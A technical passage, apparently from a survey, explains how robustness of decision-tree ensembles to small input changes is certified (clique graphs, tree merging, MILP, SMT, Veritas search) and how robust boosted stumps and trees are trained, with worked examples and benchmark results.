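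Among models trained in the same way, larger ones take longer to verify. Gerlach and colleagues found that the verification time for random forests grew exponentially, or as a large polynomial, in both the depth and the number of trees. Cutting a forest to a tenth of its trees made verification between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster.

Someone who can choose the model may also avoid the problem. Calzavara and colleagues note that the hardness result covers arbitrary ensembles, and they restrict training to a class of ensembles that a certifier can handle in nearly linear time.

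### Leaf boxes as a graph

Chen and colleagues describe the difficulty more precisely by turning the ensemble into a graph. Every leaf whose box touches the ball becomes a vertex. An edge joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap, meaning that some input reaches both. Trees A and B have three leaves each, and all six are within reach of x:

| | B1: x_1 < 0.45, x_2 ≥ 0.55 (value −1) | B2: x_1 < 0.45, x_2 < 0.55 (value +1.5) | B3: x_1 ≥ 0.45 (value +1.5) |
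|---|---|---|---|
| A1: x_1 < 0.45, x_2 < 0.45 (value −1) | no overlap | 0.5 | no overlap |
| A2: x_1 < 0.45, x_2 ≥ 0.45 (value +1.5) | 0.5 | 3 | no overlap |
| A3: x_1 ≥ 0.45 (value +1.5) | no overlap | no overlap | 3 |

Only four of the nine pairs overlap, and the lowest sum among them is the true minimum of 0.5. The tree-wise bound is the lowest sum over all nine pairs, whether or not they overlap, and it comes from A1 and B1.

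With more trees, a certifier needs sets of leaves, one from each tree, that a single input can reach together. Because the leaves are boxes, it is enough to check them in pairs. If every two boxes in a set overlap, then all of them share a point. For a single feature, the interval with the largest left end overlaps the interval with the smallest right end, so every point between those two ends belongs to all the intervals. Choosing such a point for each feature gives a point inside every box. The ball is also a box, so it can be included in the set to find a common point inside the ball.

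This property depends on the shape of the leaves. Three slanted strips can overlap in pairs without all three sharing a point, so for trees with slanted splits, the graph would include combinations that no input can reach.

A set of vertices that are all joined to one another is a clique. In an ensemble of K trees, every clique with K vertices corresponds to a reachable combination of leaves, and every reachable combination corresponds to such a clique. Exact certification therefore amounts to finding the clique with the lowest total value. With n leaves per tree and d features, Chen and colleagues show that this takes

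min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}

steps. The first term counts the ways to pick one leaf from each tree. The second comes from the geometry of boxes. Along each feature, the Kn boxes have at most 2Kn ends between them. These ends cut the space into roughly (2Kn)^d cells, and no tree switches to a different leaf inside a cell.

The running time is polynomial if the number of trees is fixed, because n^K is then a fixed power of n. It is also polynomial if the number of features is fixed. For 100 trees with 16 leaves each, the first term is about 10^120. With two features, the second term is 3,200², or about 10 million, which a computer can easily handle. With the 784 pixels of a digit image, the second term is far larger than the first, so it does not help. The ensembles in the 3-SAT proof fit neither case, because a longer formula has more clauses and variables and so needs more trees and features.

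A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical, and a problem can sometimes be solved quickly even when the bound is huge. Chen and colleagues' diabetes model has 20 trees of depth 5 and eight features. The formula gives about 10^30 for the first term and 10^25 for the second, yet a MILP solver took an average of 0.061 seconds per patient.

### Tightening the bound by merging trees

Chen and colleagues use the graph to build a series of bounds between the tree-wise bound and the exact answer. They divide the trees into small groups and list every reachable combination of leaves within each group. The intersection of overlapping boxes is also a box, so each combination can be treated as a single leaf whose value is the sum of its members' values. Each group then acts as one larger tree, and the sum of the groups' minima is a new lower bound. This bound is at least as tight as the tree-wise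 bound because it excludes combinations of leaves within a group that no input can reach together.

Adding a third tree to the example shows the steps. Tree C returns −1 where feature 1 is at least 0.55 and +1.5 elsewhere.

| Grouping | Sum of the minima | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | −1 − 1 − 1 | −3 |
| A and B merged, C separate | 0.5 − 1 | −0.5 |
| All three merged | 2 | 2 |

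Merging A and B removes the conflict over feature 2. But A and B reach their joint minimum only where feature 1 is below 0.45, and C reaches its minimum only where feature 1 is at least 0.55. A certifier has to merge all three trees to rule out combining these minima.

The method repeats the merging level by level. With pairs, each group contains two trees after one level, four after two and eight after three. The bound is exact once all the trees are in one group, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially as the groups grow, so in practice the user stops after a few levels.

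Chen and colleagues also describe a refinement that keeps the edges between neighbouring groups. It treats the groups as a chain and finds the lowest-valued path from the first to the last, moving only between boxes that overlap. In the example, the order A, B, C gives the exact value of 2 without merging. The order A, C, B gives only −0.5, because A1 and B1 both overlap the same leaf of C and the method never checks whether they overlap each other. On the HIGGS particle-physics dataset, the refinement improved the bound from 79% to 82% of the true distance to the nearest counterexample, but took 17 times as long.

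With only a little merging, the certified distance on nine datasets with ordinary boosted trees averaged between 66% and 100% of the true one, and the method was 3.4 to 3,163 times faster than MILP. The largest speed-up was on HIGGS, with a model of 300 trees of depth 8, where MILP took 68 minutes per input and the merging method took 1.29 seconds.

Chen and colleagues tested one of their robustly trained models, which had 200 trees and distinguished all ten digits of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Using groups of four trees, they certified 78% of the test images at ε = 0.2. This is a lower limit, since the bound can fail to certify robust images. Each image took 12.6 seconds, compared with about 10 minutes for MILP. At these speeds, all 10,000 test images would take about 35 hours with merging and 70 days with MILP if processed one at a time.

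### Handing the problem to a general solver

The MILP method encodes the whole ensemble as a set of linear constraints. A binary variable records whether each comparison is true, and another variable for each leaf records whether the input reaches it. Kantchelian and colleagues add four kinds of constraint:

- Comparisons on the same feature must agree with one another. If x_2 < 0.45 is true, then x_2 < 0.55 must be true as well.
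- Each tree must have exactly one active leaf, and the comparisons on the path to that leaf must match it.
- The active leaves must add up to a total that changes the prediction.
- No feature may move by more than b, the quantity that the solver minimises.

In the two-tree example, let q_1 be 1 if x_2 < 0.45 and q_2 be 1 if x_2 < 0.55. Consistency requires q_1 ≤ q_2. Leaf A1 can be active only if q_1 = 1, and leaf B1 only if q_2 = 0, so the inequality prevents the solver from activating both leaves, the combination that made the tree-wise bound loose.

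The solver uses branch and bound. It fixes some of the binary variables, computes a bound for the rest, and drops any branch that cannot beat the best solution so far. When it finishes, it returns the exact distance and the nearest counterexample. The encoding can also express links between features. For example, if a category occupies several columns, one extra equation can require that exactly one of them equals 1.

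One way to simplify the problem is to let the binary variables take fractional values, which turns it into an ordinary linear program. The result is still a valid lower bound on the distance, but a very loose one, because a comparison can be partly true and then adds only part of the distance it would otherwise require. On the robust MNIST model, this relaxation certified an average radius of 0.019, when the true average was 0.264. It also saved little time, taking 515 seconds per image compared with 615 for the exact method.

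Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers take logical formulas instead of linear constraints. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applies one called Z3 to models that predict how far the ground slides sideways in an earthquake. It encodes each tree as a nested if-then-else expression, and the solver searches for an input that violates a physical rule. The solver either finds such an input or proves that none exists. In *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) write that SMT solvers tend to be slower than MILP solvers on tree ensembles and that the MILP formulation is still the most widely used approach.

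Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, runs a program on a set of inputs at once and computes a set that contains every possible output. *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) introduces silva, a tool that does this with boxes. Boxes suit trees well, and silva can perform complete checks and return concrete counterexamples. Devos, Meert and Davis left silva out of their comparison because it doesn't estimate the distance to the nearest counterexample. They add that its published MNIST tests covered only changes of less than one grey level, the easiest case.

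### Searching the lowest combinations first

Merging spends most of its effort on combinations that have nothing to do with the minimum. Devos, Meert and Davis's tool, Veritas, searches the same graph but builds combinations one leaf at a time and always extends the one that could still end up lowest. It ranks a partial combination by adding two numbers:

1. the values of the leaves chosen so far, and
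2. for each remaining tree, the lowest value among the leaves that overlap all the chosen ones.

The second number can be too low but never too high, so the rank is a lower bound on every way of completing the combination. This makes the search an instance of A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The first complete combination that reaches the front of the queue is the exact minimum. (The paper describes the search as a maximisation, which only reverses the signs.)

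With trees A, B and C, the search starts from an empty combination whose rank is the tree-wise bound, −3. It then tries each leaf of A:

| Leaf of A | Lowest compatible value in B | Lowest compatible value in C | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (−1) | +1.5 | +1.5 | 2 |
| A2 (+1.5) | −1 | +1.5 | 2 |
| A3 (+1.5) | +1.5 | −1 | 2 |

Every option now ranks 2, so the worst-case margin is at least 2 and the input is robust. The search can stop without completing any combination, while the merging method had to combine all three trees to reach the same bound.

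If the search runs out of time, the lowest rank in the queue is still a valid lower bound. Veritas also runs a version of the search that favours nearly complete combinations, which quickly produces actual inputs. These inputs bound the minimum from above and may be counterexamples.

The methods therefore differ most in what they return when someone stops them early:

| Method | If it finishes | If it stops early |
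|---|---|---|
| Tree-wise bound | A lower bound on the margin | Not needed, since it takes linear time |
| Merging | The exact minimum | A lower bound, but no counterexample |
| MILP | The exact distance and the nearest counterexample | Bounds on the distance, usually loose |
| SMT | A counterexample or a proof that none exists | No answer |
| Veritas | The exact minimum and an input that attains it | Bounds from both sides, usually with a concrete input |

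Any positive lower bound in the last column is a valid certificate, so a certifier is useful once it raises the bound above zero, even if it doesn't finish. Gerlach and colleagues point out that checking whether an input is robust at one fixed ε is also potentially much easier than finding the exact distance.

### Measured against one another

Devos, Meert and Davis ran merging, MILP and Veritas on boosted ensembles with the same tree counts and depths as Chen and colleagues' models. The percentages are the average certified distance as a share of the exact distance, which they computed with MILP.

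| Dataset | MILP time | Merging time | Merging distance | Veritas time | Veritas distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover type | 37.3 s | 2.88 s | 56.9% | 0.51 s | 99.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 s | 0.25 s | 86.8% | 6.47 s | 90.8% |
| HIGGS | 2,640 s | 2.87 s | 46.3% | 1.45 s | 88.1% |
| ijcnn1 | 9.31 s | 2.82 s | 90% | 0.33 s | 99.5% |
| MNIST | 30.2 s | 4.26 s | 83.5% | 2.21 s | 85.5% |
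| Web spam | 36.2 s | 1.17 s | 68.5% | 1.34 s | 94.7% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.66 s | 0.07 s | 91.7% | 1.6 s | 95.1% |

Veritas gave the tighter bound on all seven datasets and was faster than merging on four. MILP was exact and also faster than Veritas on the digits 2 and 6, so it is worth trying first on a model of moderate size. On HIGGS, merging gave a bound that was only 46.3% of the true distance, while Chen and colleagues had reported 79% for an ensemble of the same size. The tightness of a bound evidently depends on the trained model and the settings as well as the method.

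Merging is also hard to control. For ten inputs from the forest data, merging two levels took an average of 0.43 seconds and three levels took 11 seconds. The fourth level ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes. A user with five seconds per input can therefore merge only two levels, which gives a looser bound than three. Veritas improves its bounds in small steps and never used more than 150 megabytes in these experiments.

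MILP can also stop early, but its bounds stay far apart until just before it finds the answer. The MILP runs took 114 hours in total, and stopping each one as soon as its bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes. The Veritas runs took 2.7 hours, and 82% of the results were within 20% of the exact distance.

On smaller models, Veritas often finds the exact distance to the nearest counterexample. In the 2020 version of the paper, Devos and colleagues used an MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5 and searched for the smallest change that would make it classify one digit as another chosen digit. In 99% of 1,260 searches, Veritas proved that the change it found was the smallest possible. Pixel values are whole numbers, so a counterexample at one grey level and a proof of robustness at the level below establish the exact distance.

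### Verifiers from 2024 to 2026

Several recent papers extend these methods to questions other than robustness at a single input. Devos, Cascioli and Davis adapted Veritas to targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants the model to predict a particular class. Earlier verifiers compared the classes two at a time, which is enough to certify that a prediction cannot change, but a targeted attack has to make the chosen class beat all the others at the same input.

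In one example, a forest gives three classes the scores 15, 6 and 18 on one input and 16, 20 and 8 on another. The first class beats the second on one input and the third on the other, but it doesn't have the highest score on either. On six benchmark datasets, pairwise comparison left between 7% and 30% of the targeted questions unanswered for boosted trees. The new method answered them all in an average of 1.1 seconds or less, though the researchers had deliberately chosen models small enough to avoid timeouts.

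*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) speeds up the search for thousands of counterexamples by allowing changes only to a small set of relevant features. With a MILP solver and random forests, this made the search between 2.7 and 25 times faster on ten datasets. On the forest cover data, the time fell from 5.6 hours to 13 minutes, but the restricted search missed 10.7% of the cases in which a counterexample existed. A search that finds no counterexample is therefore not a certificate of robustness, because changing an excluded feature might still flip the prediction.

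*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) addresses how many inputs are sensitive to a change, instead of whether any such input exists. Counting these inputs is harder than finding one, and the paper's tool, XCount, completed fewer than half of the test problems once the ensembles had more than 400 distinct comparisons. Another framework that analyses sensitivity, using MILP combined with SMT, has handled ensembles of 800 trees.

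The 2016 MILP formulation is still used for ordinary certification. Gerlach and colleagues used it in their 2025 study with the open-source solver SCIP, and allowed each training method up to 48 hours per dataset for training, tuning and verification combined.

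## Training boosted stumps on the exact worst-case loss

Boosting compares thousands of possible splits before it adds one, and robust boosting needs the worst-case margin of every training point for each split. Exact certifiers for ensembles of deeper trees are too slow for this. Exact certification for a sum of stumps is fast enough for Andriushchenko and Hein to use it in every training round.

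### An example with four points

Take one feature, ε = 0.1 and four training points:

| Point | Label | Values within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0.45 | −1 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.8 | +1 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

A threshold of 0.475 separates the two classes perfectly, but an attacker can move both middle points across it. Suppose the stump returns u below the threshold and v above it, with v at least as large as u. The robust exponential loss is then

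e^u + e^v + e^(−u) + e^(−v)

The first two terms come from the negative points. The attacker can't move 0.2 across the threshold, but moves 0.45 to the right, where the output is higher. The positive points give the other two terms in the same way. The sum is smallest at u = v = 0, where it equals 4.00, and choosing v below u doesn't help. A model that returns 0 everywhere also has a loss of 4.00, so no stump at this threshold improves on it. Ordinary training, with outputs limited to between −1 and 1, would choose u = −1 and v = 1. That stump has an ordinary loss of 1.47 and a robust loss of 6.17.

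A threshold of 0.325 lies outside all four intervals. Only the point 0.2 is on the left, so the best output there is −1, the lowest allowed, with a loss of 0.37. The right side has one negative and two positive points, so the best output there is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, with a loss of 2√2, or about 2.83. The total loss is about 3.20.

This stump misclassifies 0.45 even without an attack, but no allowed change can make it misclassify the other three points. Its robust training error is one in four, compared with two in four for the accurate stump. No model could achieve a lower error, because the intervals around 0.45 and 0.5 overlap between 0.4 and 0.55, and a model can give each input in the overlap only one label.

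### Only one feature changes

A training point's robust loss is L(G(x, y)), the loss at its worst-case margin, so the training step only needs the new value of G(x, y). For a sum of stumps, this margin is the sum of one minimum per feature, written G_k(x, y) for feature k. A new stump f on feature j affects only one of these minima:

G_new(x, y) = Σ_{k≠j} G_k(x, y) + min over |δ_j| ≤ ε of [yF_j(x_j + δ_j) + yf(x_j + δ_j)]

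The algorithm can compute the other minima once and reuse them for every threshold it tries on feature j.

The threshold b of the new stump may divide the interval from x_j − ε to x_j + ε into two parts. Let h_l be the lowest value of yF_j on the part below b, and h_r the lowest value on the part from b upwards. The new stump adds yw_l on both parts and yw_r only on the upper one. The new minimum for feature j is therefore yw_l plus

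- h_r + yw_r, if the whole interval is at or above b,
- h_l, if the whole interval is below b,
- the smaller of h_l and h_r + yw_r, if b divides the interval.

In the last case, the attacker chooses the side, and adding a stump can change that choice. Take the three-stump ensemble from the section on exact certification, at x = (0.5, 0.4) with label +1 and ε = 0.1. The minima were −0.1 for feature 1 and 0.3 for feature 2, for a worst-case margin of 0.2. Suppose training adds a stump on feature 1 with b = 0.5, w_l = 0.4 and w_r = −0.5. The lowest old value is −0.1 below 0.5 and 0.2 from 0.5 upwards, so the attacker compares −0.1 with 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The worst case therefore moves from the left end of the interval to the right end. The new worst-case margin is 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.4.

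### Why the fit is convex

For a fixed threshold, the remaining task is to choose w_l and w_r to minimize the sum of the robust losses. Andriushchenko and Hein prove that the robust loss is jointly convex in w_l and w_r, so every local minimum of the sum is also a global minimum, even though each term contains a min operation.

The proof takes one training point at a time. For any particular change δ, the margin is a constant plus yw_l, plus yw_r if the changed input is at or above the threshold. This is a linear function of (w_l, w_r), apart from the constant. The worst-case margin m(w_l, w_r) is the minimum of such functions, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. So if p and q are two choices of (w_l, w_r) and t is between 0 and 1,

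m(tp + (1 − t)q) ≥ t·m(p) + (1 − t)·m(q)

Applying L reverses the inequality because L is decreasing, and the convexity of L gives the second step:

L(m(tp + (1 − t)q)) ≤ L(t·m(p) + (1 − t)·m(q)) ≤ t·L(m(p)) + (1 − t)·L(m(q))

This is the definition of convexity, so each point's robust loss is convex. The sum of these losses is also convex, so every local minimum is global. The argument works for any decreasing convex loss, including the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−yF(x))). It does not establish convexity in the threshold, so the algorithm has to compare thresholds one by one.

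### Fitting the two values

The algorithm uses coordinate descent, which minimises over w_l with w_r fixed, then over w_r with w_l fixed, and repeats. With the exponential loss, the first of these steps has a formula. Once w_r is fixed, the side on which each point's worst case falls is also fixed. Each point gets a weight exp(−c), where c is the part of its worst-case margin that doesn't involve the new stump. Let P_l and N_l be the total weights of the positive and negative points whose worst case is on the left, and P_r and N_r the totals for the right. Then

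w_l = ½ ln[(P_l + e^(−w_r)·P_r) / (N_l + e^(w_r)·N_r)]

This is the ordinary boosting formula ½ ln(W₊/W₋), with the weights on the right rescaled to account for the jump.

w_r has no such formula, because changing it can move a point's worst case to the other side of the threshold, which also moves the point's weight from one total to another. The loss is convex in w_r, so its slope never decreases, and the algorithm can find the minimum by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval according to the sign of the slope. For losses other than the exponential, it can find both values this way.

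Coordinate descent on w_l and w_r does not get stuck away from the minimum, even though the loss has a kink wherever a point's worst case switches sides of the split. Kinks can cause this problem in a convex function, but here the condition for a kink, h_l = h_r + yw_r, involves only w_r. The loss is therefore smooth in w_l, so a pair that is optimal in each variable separately is also optimal in both together.

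Sometimes the best value is infinite. In the example, the only point to the left of 0.325 is negative, so lowering the output always lowers its loss. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore clip both outputs of a stump to between −w_max and w_max. They tuned w_max on validation data from several datasets and used a value close to 1 throughout. They found that the cap is also a useful regulariser, although it usually increases the number of rounds needed.

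### Which thresholds to try

The algorithm tries only thresholds just outside the points' intervals, at x_ij − ε − ν and x_ij + ε + ν for each training point i, where ν is as small as the computer's precision allows. These can be enough because, for a first stump with fixed outputs, the robust loss changes only when the threshold enters or leaves some point's interval. When it leaves, the attacker can no longer choose which side of the threshold that point falls on, so the point's loss can only fall or stay the same. Some best threshold must therefore lie just outside an interval. In the example, the accurate threshold of 0.475 is not one of the candidates.

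Thresholds often tie. In the example, the loss is 3.20 for every threshold above 0.3 and up to 0.4, and for every threshold above 0.55 and up to 0.7. Andriushchenko and Hein choose the middle of a run of tied thresholds, which leaves more room on both sides. An implementation also has to check the loss at the midpoint. Here, all the candidates between 0.3 and 0.7 tie, but the midpoint, 0.5, has a loss of 4.00.

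The sliding argument has a gap when earlier stumps already split on the same feature. Suppose the ensemble already contained the stump at 0.475 with outputs −1 and 1. The best next step would be to cancel it with an opposite stump at the same threshold, which would reduce the robust loss from 6.17 to 4.00. But 0.475 is not a candidate threshold, and the best candidate reduces the loss only to 5.93. Robust training would not have added that first stump, so the gap may rarely matter in practice. Adding the feature's existing thresholds to the candidate list would close the gap.

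### The cost of a round

There are up to 2n candidate thresholds for n training points. For each candidate, the algorithm computes h_l and h_r at every point, which takes up to O(T log T) steps per point in an ensemble of T stumps. Each feature therefore takes O(n² T log T) steps, and the algorithm normally checks every feature before it chooses the stump with the lowest total loss.

The main obstacle is that the number of combinations of a training point and a threshold can grow with the square of n. The non-coding RNA dataset has 59,535 training points, so one feature can require about seven billion combinations in every round. A reviewer of Andriushchenko and Hein's paper warned that this could be prohibitive for very large datasets. Images have far fewer than 2n thresholds per feature, because a pixel stored with 256 grey levels has at most 512 candidates, no matter how many images there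 are.

Andriushchenko and Hein's published code can also test only a sample of the thresholds. This may miss the best threshold, but in their experience a reasonable sample size doesn't reduce robust accuracy. Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, later reduced the computational complexity of training a provably robust tree to O(n log n), using a loss that counts the points an attacker can get misclassified.

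### An optimal step does not make an optimal ensemble

Apart from the gap in the candidate list and the effect of clipping, each round finds the best single stump to add to the current ensemble. Clipping the best unrestricted values doesn't always give the best values within the cap. Boosting never changes earlier stumps, so even if every addition is the best available, the finished ensemble may be worse than another of the same size.

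In the second round of the example, the first stump's threshold is at 0.325. The best stump to add has its threshold at 0.65, or at another value that does equally well, and returns −0.46 on the left and 1 on the right.

| Model | Robust loss | Points the attacker can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 4.00 | 4 |
| One stump | 3.20 | 1 |
| Two stumps, chosen one after the other | 2.51 | 1 |
| Two stumps, chosen together | 2.29 | 1 |

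In the last row, the stump at 0.325 returns −1 and 0.9, and the stump at 0.65 returns −1 and 1. Greedy training misses this pair because the first stump alone has a loss of 3.64, above 3.20.

After the second greedy round, the ensemble misclassifies the point at 0.5 instead of the one at 0.45. The loss has fallen by more than a fifth, but the robust error has stayed the same.

The robust training loss still can't rise from one round to the next if each step is optimal, because a stump that returns zero everywhere is always an option. Because the loss is convex, the same holds with shrinkage, where boosting adds only a fraction α of each new stump. The loss after this partial step is at most α times the loss after the full step plus (1 − α) times the loss before it, so if the full step lowers the loss, the partial step does too. A lower robust training loss doesn't guarantee a lower robust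 error on test data, so Andriushchenko and Hein set aside 20% of the training data and chose the number of rounds, up to 300, that gave the lowest robust error on that held-out data.

### Where exact training stops working

The derivation requires a single margin per point. With more than two classes, Andriushchenko and Hein train one ensemble per class to separate that class from all the others. The attacker makes one change to the input, which affects every ensemble. The robust loss is then the maximum of a sum of losses, and the change that most harms one ensemble may help another. They bound this maximum by letting the attacker choose a separate change for each ensemble. They write that it is unclear how to minimise the exact loss in this setting, even though it is straightforward to certify a trained multi-class stump ensemble exactly.

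The other requirement is that the features can change independently. When only the total change is limited, the minima for the other features are no longer fixed numbers. Wang and colleagues handle this case with a table that records, for each possible amount of change, a lower bound on what the other features can contribute. The table rounds the amounts in the attacker's favour, so the resulting loss is an upper bound on the robust loss. It is still jointly convex in w_l and w_r, and they minimise it with the same coordinate descent. They found it important to start training with a small ε and increase it gradually. With the full ε from the start, the first few stumps allow too much perturbation, which makes it harder to explore how the features interact during training.

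### Training on the stump-by-stump bound

Andriushchenko and Hein also trained stumps on a looser objective that lets the attacker change the input differently for each stump. For each training point, the earlier stumps then contribute only the sum of their separate minima. The new stump contributes yw_l, plus yw_r if the interval is entirely at or above b, or if b splits the interval and yw_r is negative. The algorithm doesn't need h_l or h_r, so it doesn't scan the earlier thresholds.

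For the four-stump ensemble above, this bound is much too pessimistic. The separate minima of the first three stumps add up to −0.7, and the new stump's minimum is −0.1, so the bound is −0.8, while the exact worst-case margin is 0.4.

On real data, the two objectives gave similar results. Andriushchenko and Hein compared them on eight datasets, and training on the bound took about a quarter as long on average as training on the exact loss. The exact loss had its largest advantage on traffic signs for a speed limit of 100 and roadworks, where its robust test error was 6.7%, compared with 8.9% for the bound, a difference of about 30 images out of 1,380. On the diabetes data, the exact loss gave 31.8% and the bound 33.1%, a difference of two patients out of 154. The bound did slightly better on three datasets, by at most 0.7 percentage points. This can happen because both methods minimise an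 exponential loss on the training data, and a lower training loss doesn't guarantee fewer test errors.

This is partly because the two objectives are identical in the first round, when there are no earlier stumps to conflict with. The exactly trained models for diabetes and breast cancer contain only one and two stumps, respectively, so there were few rounds in which the objectives could differ. On images, the stumps can spread over hundreds of pixels, and stumps on different pixels never conflict.

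That can't explain the RNA data, where the exactly trained model has 16 stumps on at most eight features and the robust errors are still 22.6% and 22.4%. The direction of the jumps probably matters more there. For a positive point, if all the jumps within reach on a feature go in the same direction, every stump reaches its minimum at the same end of the interval (the left if they go up, the right if they go down), and the bound is exact. A conflict for a positive point requires the output to go up at one threshold and back down at a higher one, with both thresholds inside the interval.

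Such a pair creates a bump narrower than 2ε, which is unlikely to lower the robust training loss. An attacker can move each point anywhere in an interval 2ε wide, so it can always move a positive point off the bump, and the bump doesn't increase that point's worst-case margin. The bump only reduces the worst-case margin of negative points within ε of it. The same holds for narrow dips with the labels reversed. In ordinary training, a narrow bump can lower the loss because it increases the margin of any positive point that lies on it.

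The test results fit this explanation. For every model trained on the bound, the stump-by-stump bound on the robust test error equalled the exact value. For the models trained on the exact loss, it was too high on only two datasets, by 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points.

Andriushchenko and Hein also trained stumps on a mixture of clean points and adversarial inputs found by a short random search, which underestimates the robust loss. This worked much worse on some of the datasets. On the digits 2 and 6, the robust test error was 22.5%, compared with 9.2% for the exact loss and 9.1% for the bound. A stronger attack might have narrowed this gap.

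## Training boosted trees on an upper bound

Training stumps on the stump-by-stump bound works about as well as training them on the exact worst-case loss. Exact certification of deeper trees is too slow to repeat for every candidate split, so Andriushchenko and Hein train those trees on the tree-wise bound.

### From a bound on the margin to a bound on the loss

Let B(x, y) be the tree-wise bound of the current ensemble F, the sum of the lowest values that its trees can each contribute within the ball. If boosting adds a tree f, the robust loss of the point satisfies

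max over |δ_k| ≤ ε of L(yF(x + δ) + yf(x + δ)) ≤ L(B(x, y) + min over |δ_k| ≤ ε of yf(x + δ))

The margin on the right side is never higher than the true worst-case margin, and L falls as the margin rises, so the right side is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The training algorithm minimises the sum of these bounds over all training points.

This formula requires only one stored number per point from the earlier trees. After each round, the algorithm finds the new tree's lowest value among the leaves that the perturbed point can reach and adds it to that number. With the exponential loss, exp(−B(x, y)) acts as the point's weight. For example, a point with an ordinary margin of 2 and a bound of −1 has weight 0.14 in ordinary boosting but 2.72 here, so it has much more influence on the next tree.

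### Growing a tree from the root down

Finding the best tree of a given size is NP-complete even without an attacker. Andriushchenko and Hein grow each tree greedily, as standard tree learners do. At every node, the algorithm tries each feature j and threshold b, fits a stump, and keeps the one with the lowest total

Σ_{i∈I} L(B(x_i, y_i) + y_i·w_l + min over |δ_j| ≤ ε of y_i·w_r·1[x_ij + δ_j ≥ b])

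I is the set of training points that can reach this node under some allowed change. A point whose interval contains the threshold can fall on either side of it, so it belongs to the training sets of both children.

Fitting the two values is simpler than in exact stump training. If w_r is positive, the right side has the higher output, so a positive point near the threshold has its worst case on the left and a negative one on the right. If w_r is negative, the sides are reversed. The algorithm fits the values once for each sign and keeps the better result. Fixing the sign fixes each point's side, so the ordinary boosting formula ½ ln(W₊/W₋) gives the best value on each side. If these values contradict the assumed sign, the best stump with that sign is a constant.

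As an example, take 14 training points in five groups, with ε = 0.1, no earlier trees and a maximum depth of two:

| Group | Points | Label | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | +1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 3 | +1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The best first split compares x_1 with 0.5. Only group 2 can cross that threshold, and its worst case is on the left. The left side then has four positive and five negative points, which gives it a value of ½ ln(4/5) = −0.11. The right side has three positive and two negative points, which gives it a value of ½ ln(3/2) = 0.20. The total loss falls from 14.00 to 13.84.

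Group 2 now belongs to both children. No further split helps on the left. On the right, the best split compares x_2 with 0.5. It puts groups 2 and 3 in a leaf with value ½ ln 4 = 0.69, and groups 4 and 5 in a leaf with value ½ ln 3 = 0.55.

### Why a good split can make the tree worse

The second split reduces the total at its own node from 8.17 to 7.46, but it increases the robust loss of the whole tree:

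| Model | Robust loss |
|---|---|
| No tree | 14.00 |
| First split only | 13.84 |
| Both splits | 14.41 |

Most of the apparent improvement comes from group 2, whose output in the right branch rises from 0.20 to 0.69. But an attacker can still move those four points to the left branch, where the output is −0.11, so their robust loss hasn't changed. Group 3 is a negative point that can't leave the right branch, and its loss does rise, from 1.22 to 2.00. The node's total includes the gain for group 2 because it is computed without the other branch.

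Andriushchenko and Hein correct this by pruning. Once a tree is complete, the algorithm works up from the leaves and removes splits according to their effect on the bound for the whole tree. In the example, it removes the second split, which brings the bound back to 13.84.

In the extreme case, which is reportedly very rare, pruning leaves only the split at the root. At the root there is no other branch to ignore, so the node's total equals the bound for the whole tree. The best stump there cannot increase the bound, because a stump that returns zero everywhere is an option. With pruning, a new tree therefore never increases the bound on the training loss. The exact robust loss lies below the bound and could still rise in a particular round.

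Shrinkage, which adds only a fraction α of each tree, preserves this guarantee because, as with stumps, the bound is convex in the leaf values when the splits are fixed. With α = 0.2, the pruned tree in the example has a loss of 13.94. Pruning has to come before shrinkage because convexity guarantees a decrease only if the unshrunk tree lowers the bound. Andriushchenko and Hein used α = 0.2 on five of their eight two-class datasets and 0.01 on the other three.

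### The cost of training

Fitting a tree takes O(n²) time in the worst case, where n is the number of training examples, compared with O(n log n) for XGBoost, a widely used boosting library. As with stumps, the robust algorithm goes through the points again for every candidate threshold, while an ordinary tree learner sorts them once and then updates running totals as the threshold passes each point. For the RNA dataset, n² is about 3.5 billion and n log₂ n is under a million. Andriushchenko and Hein consider the extra time relatively small given that the robust problem is harder.

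For the exponential loss, the quadratic cost looks avoidable. The stored bounds don't depend on the new threshold, and once the sign of w_r is fixed, each point changes sides only once as the threshold moves from left to right. Running totals would therefore work here too. (They would not work for the exact stump loss, where a point's weight depends on the threshold.)

Guo and colleagues, whose error-counting loss reduces the computation to O(n log n), also built a boosting method that minimises the same kind of upper bound. In their tests, it was about ten times faster than the 2019 method. On three tasks with 12,000 colour images each, that method had produced no result after 12 hours.

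### More than two classes

Certification uses the same score differences F_y − F_c as for stumps, but replaces the exact minimum with the tree-wise bound. The bound on each difference can be loose because it minimises each tree's contribution separately, across the trees of both classes.

Training again uses one ensemble per class and bounds the total loss by letting the attacker change the input differently for each ensemble. This allows the algorithm to train the ensembles independently but loosens the bound.

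Suppose three ensembles each have a margin of 1 on the same input. Lowering a feature reduces the second margin to −1, and raising the same feature reduces the third to −1. A single change cannot do both, so the worst total exponential loss is e^(−1) + e + e^(−1), or about 3.45. Choosing the worst change separately for each ensemble gives a total of e^(−1) + e + e, or about 5.80. Training on this larger total penalizes a combination of errors that no single input can cause.

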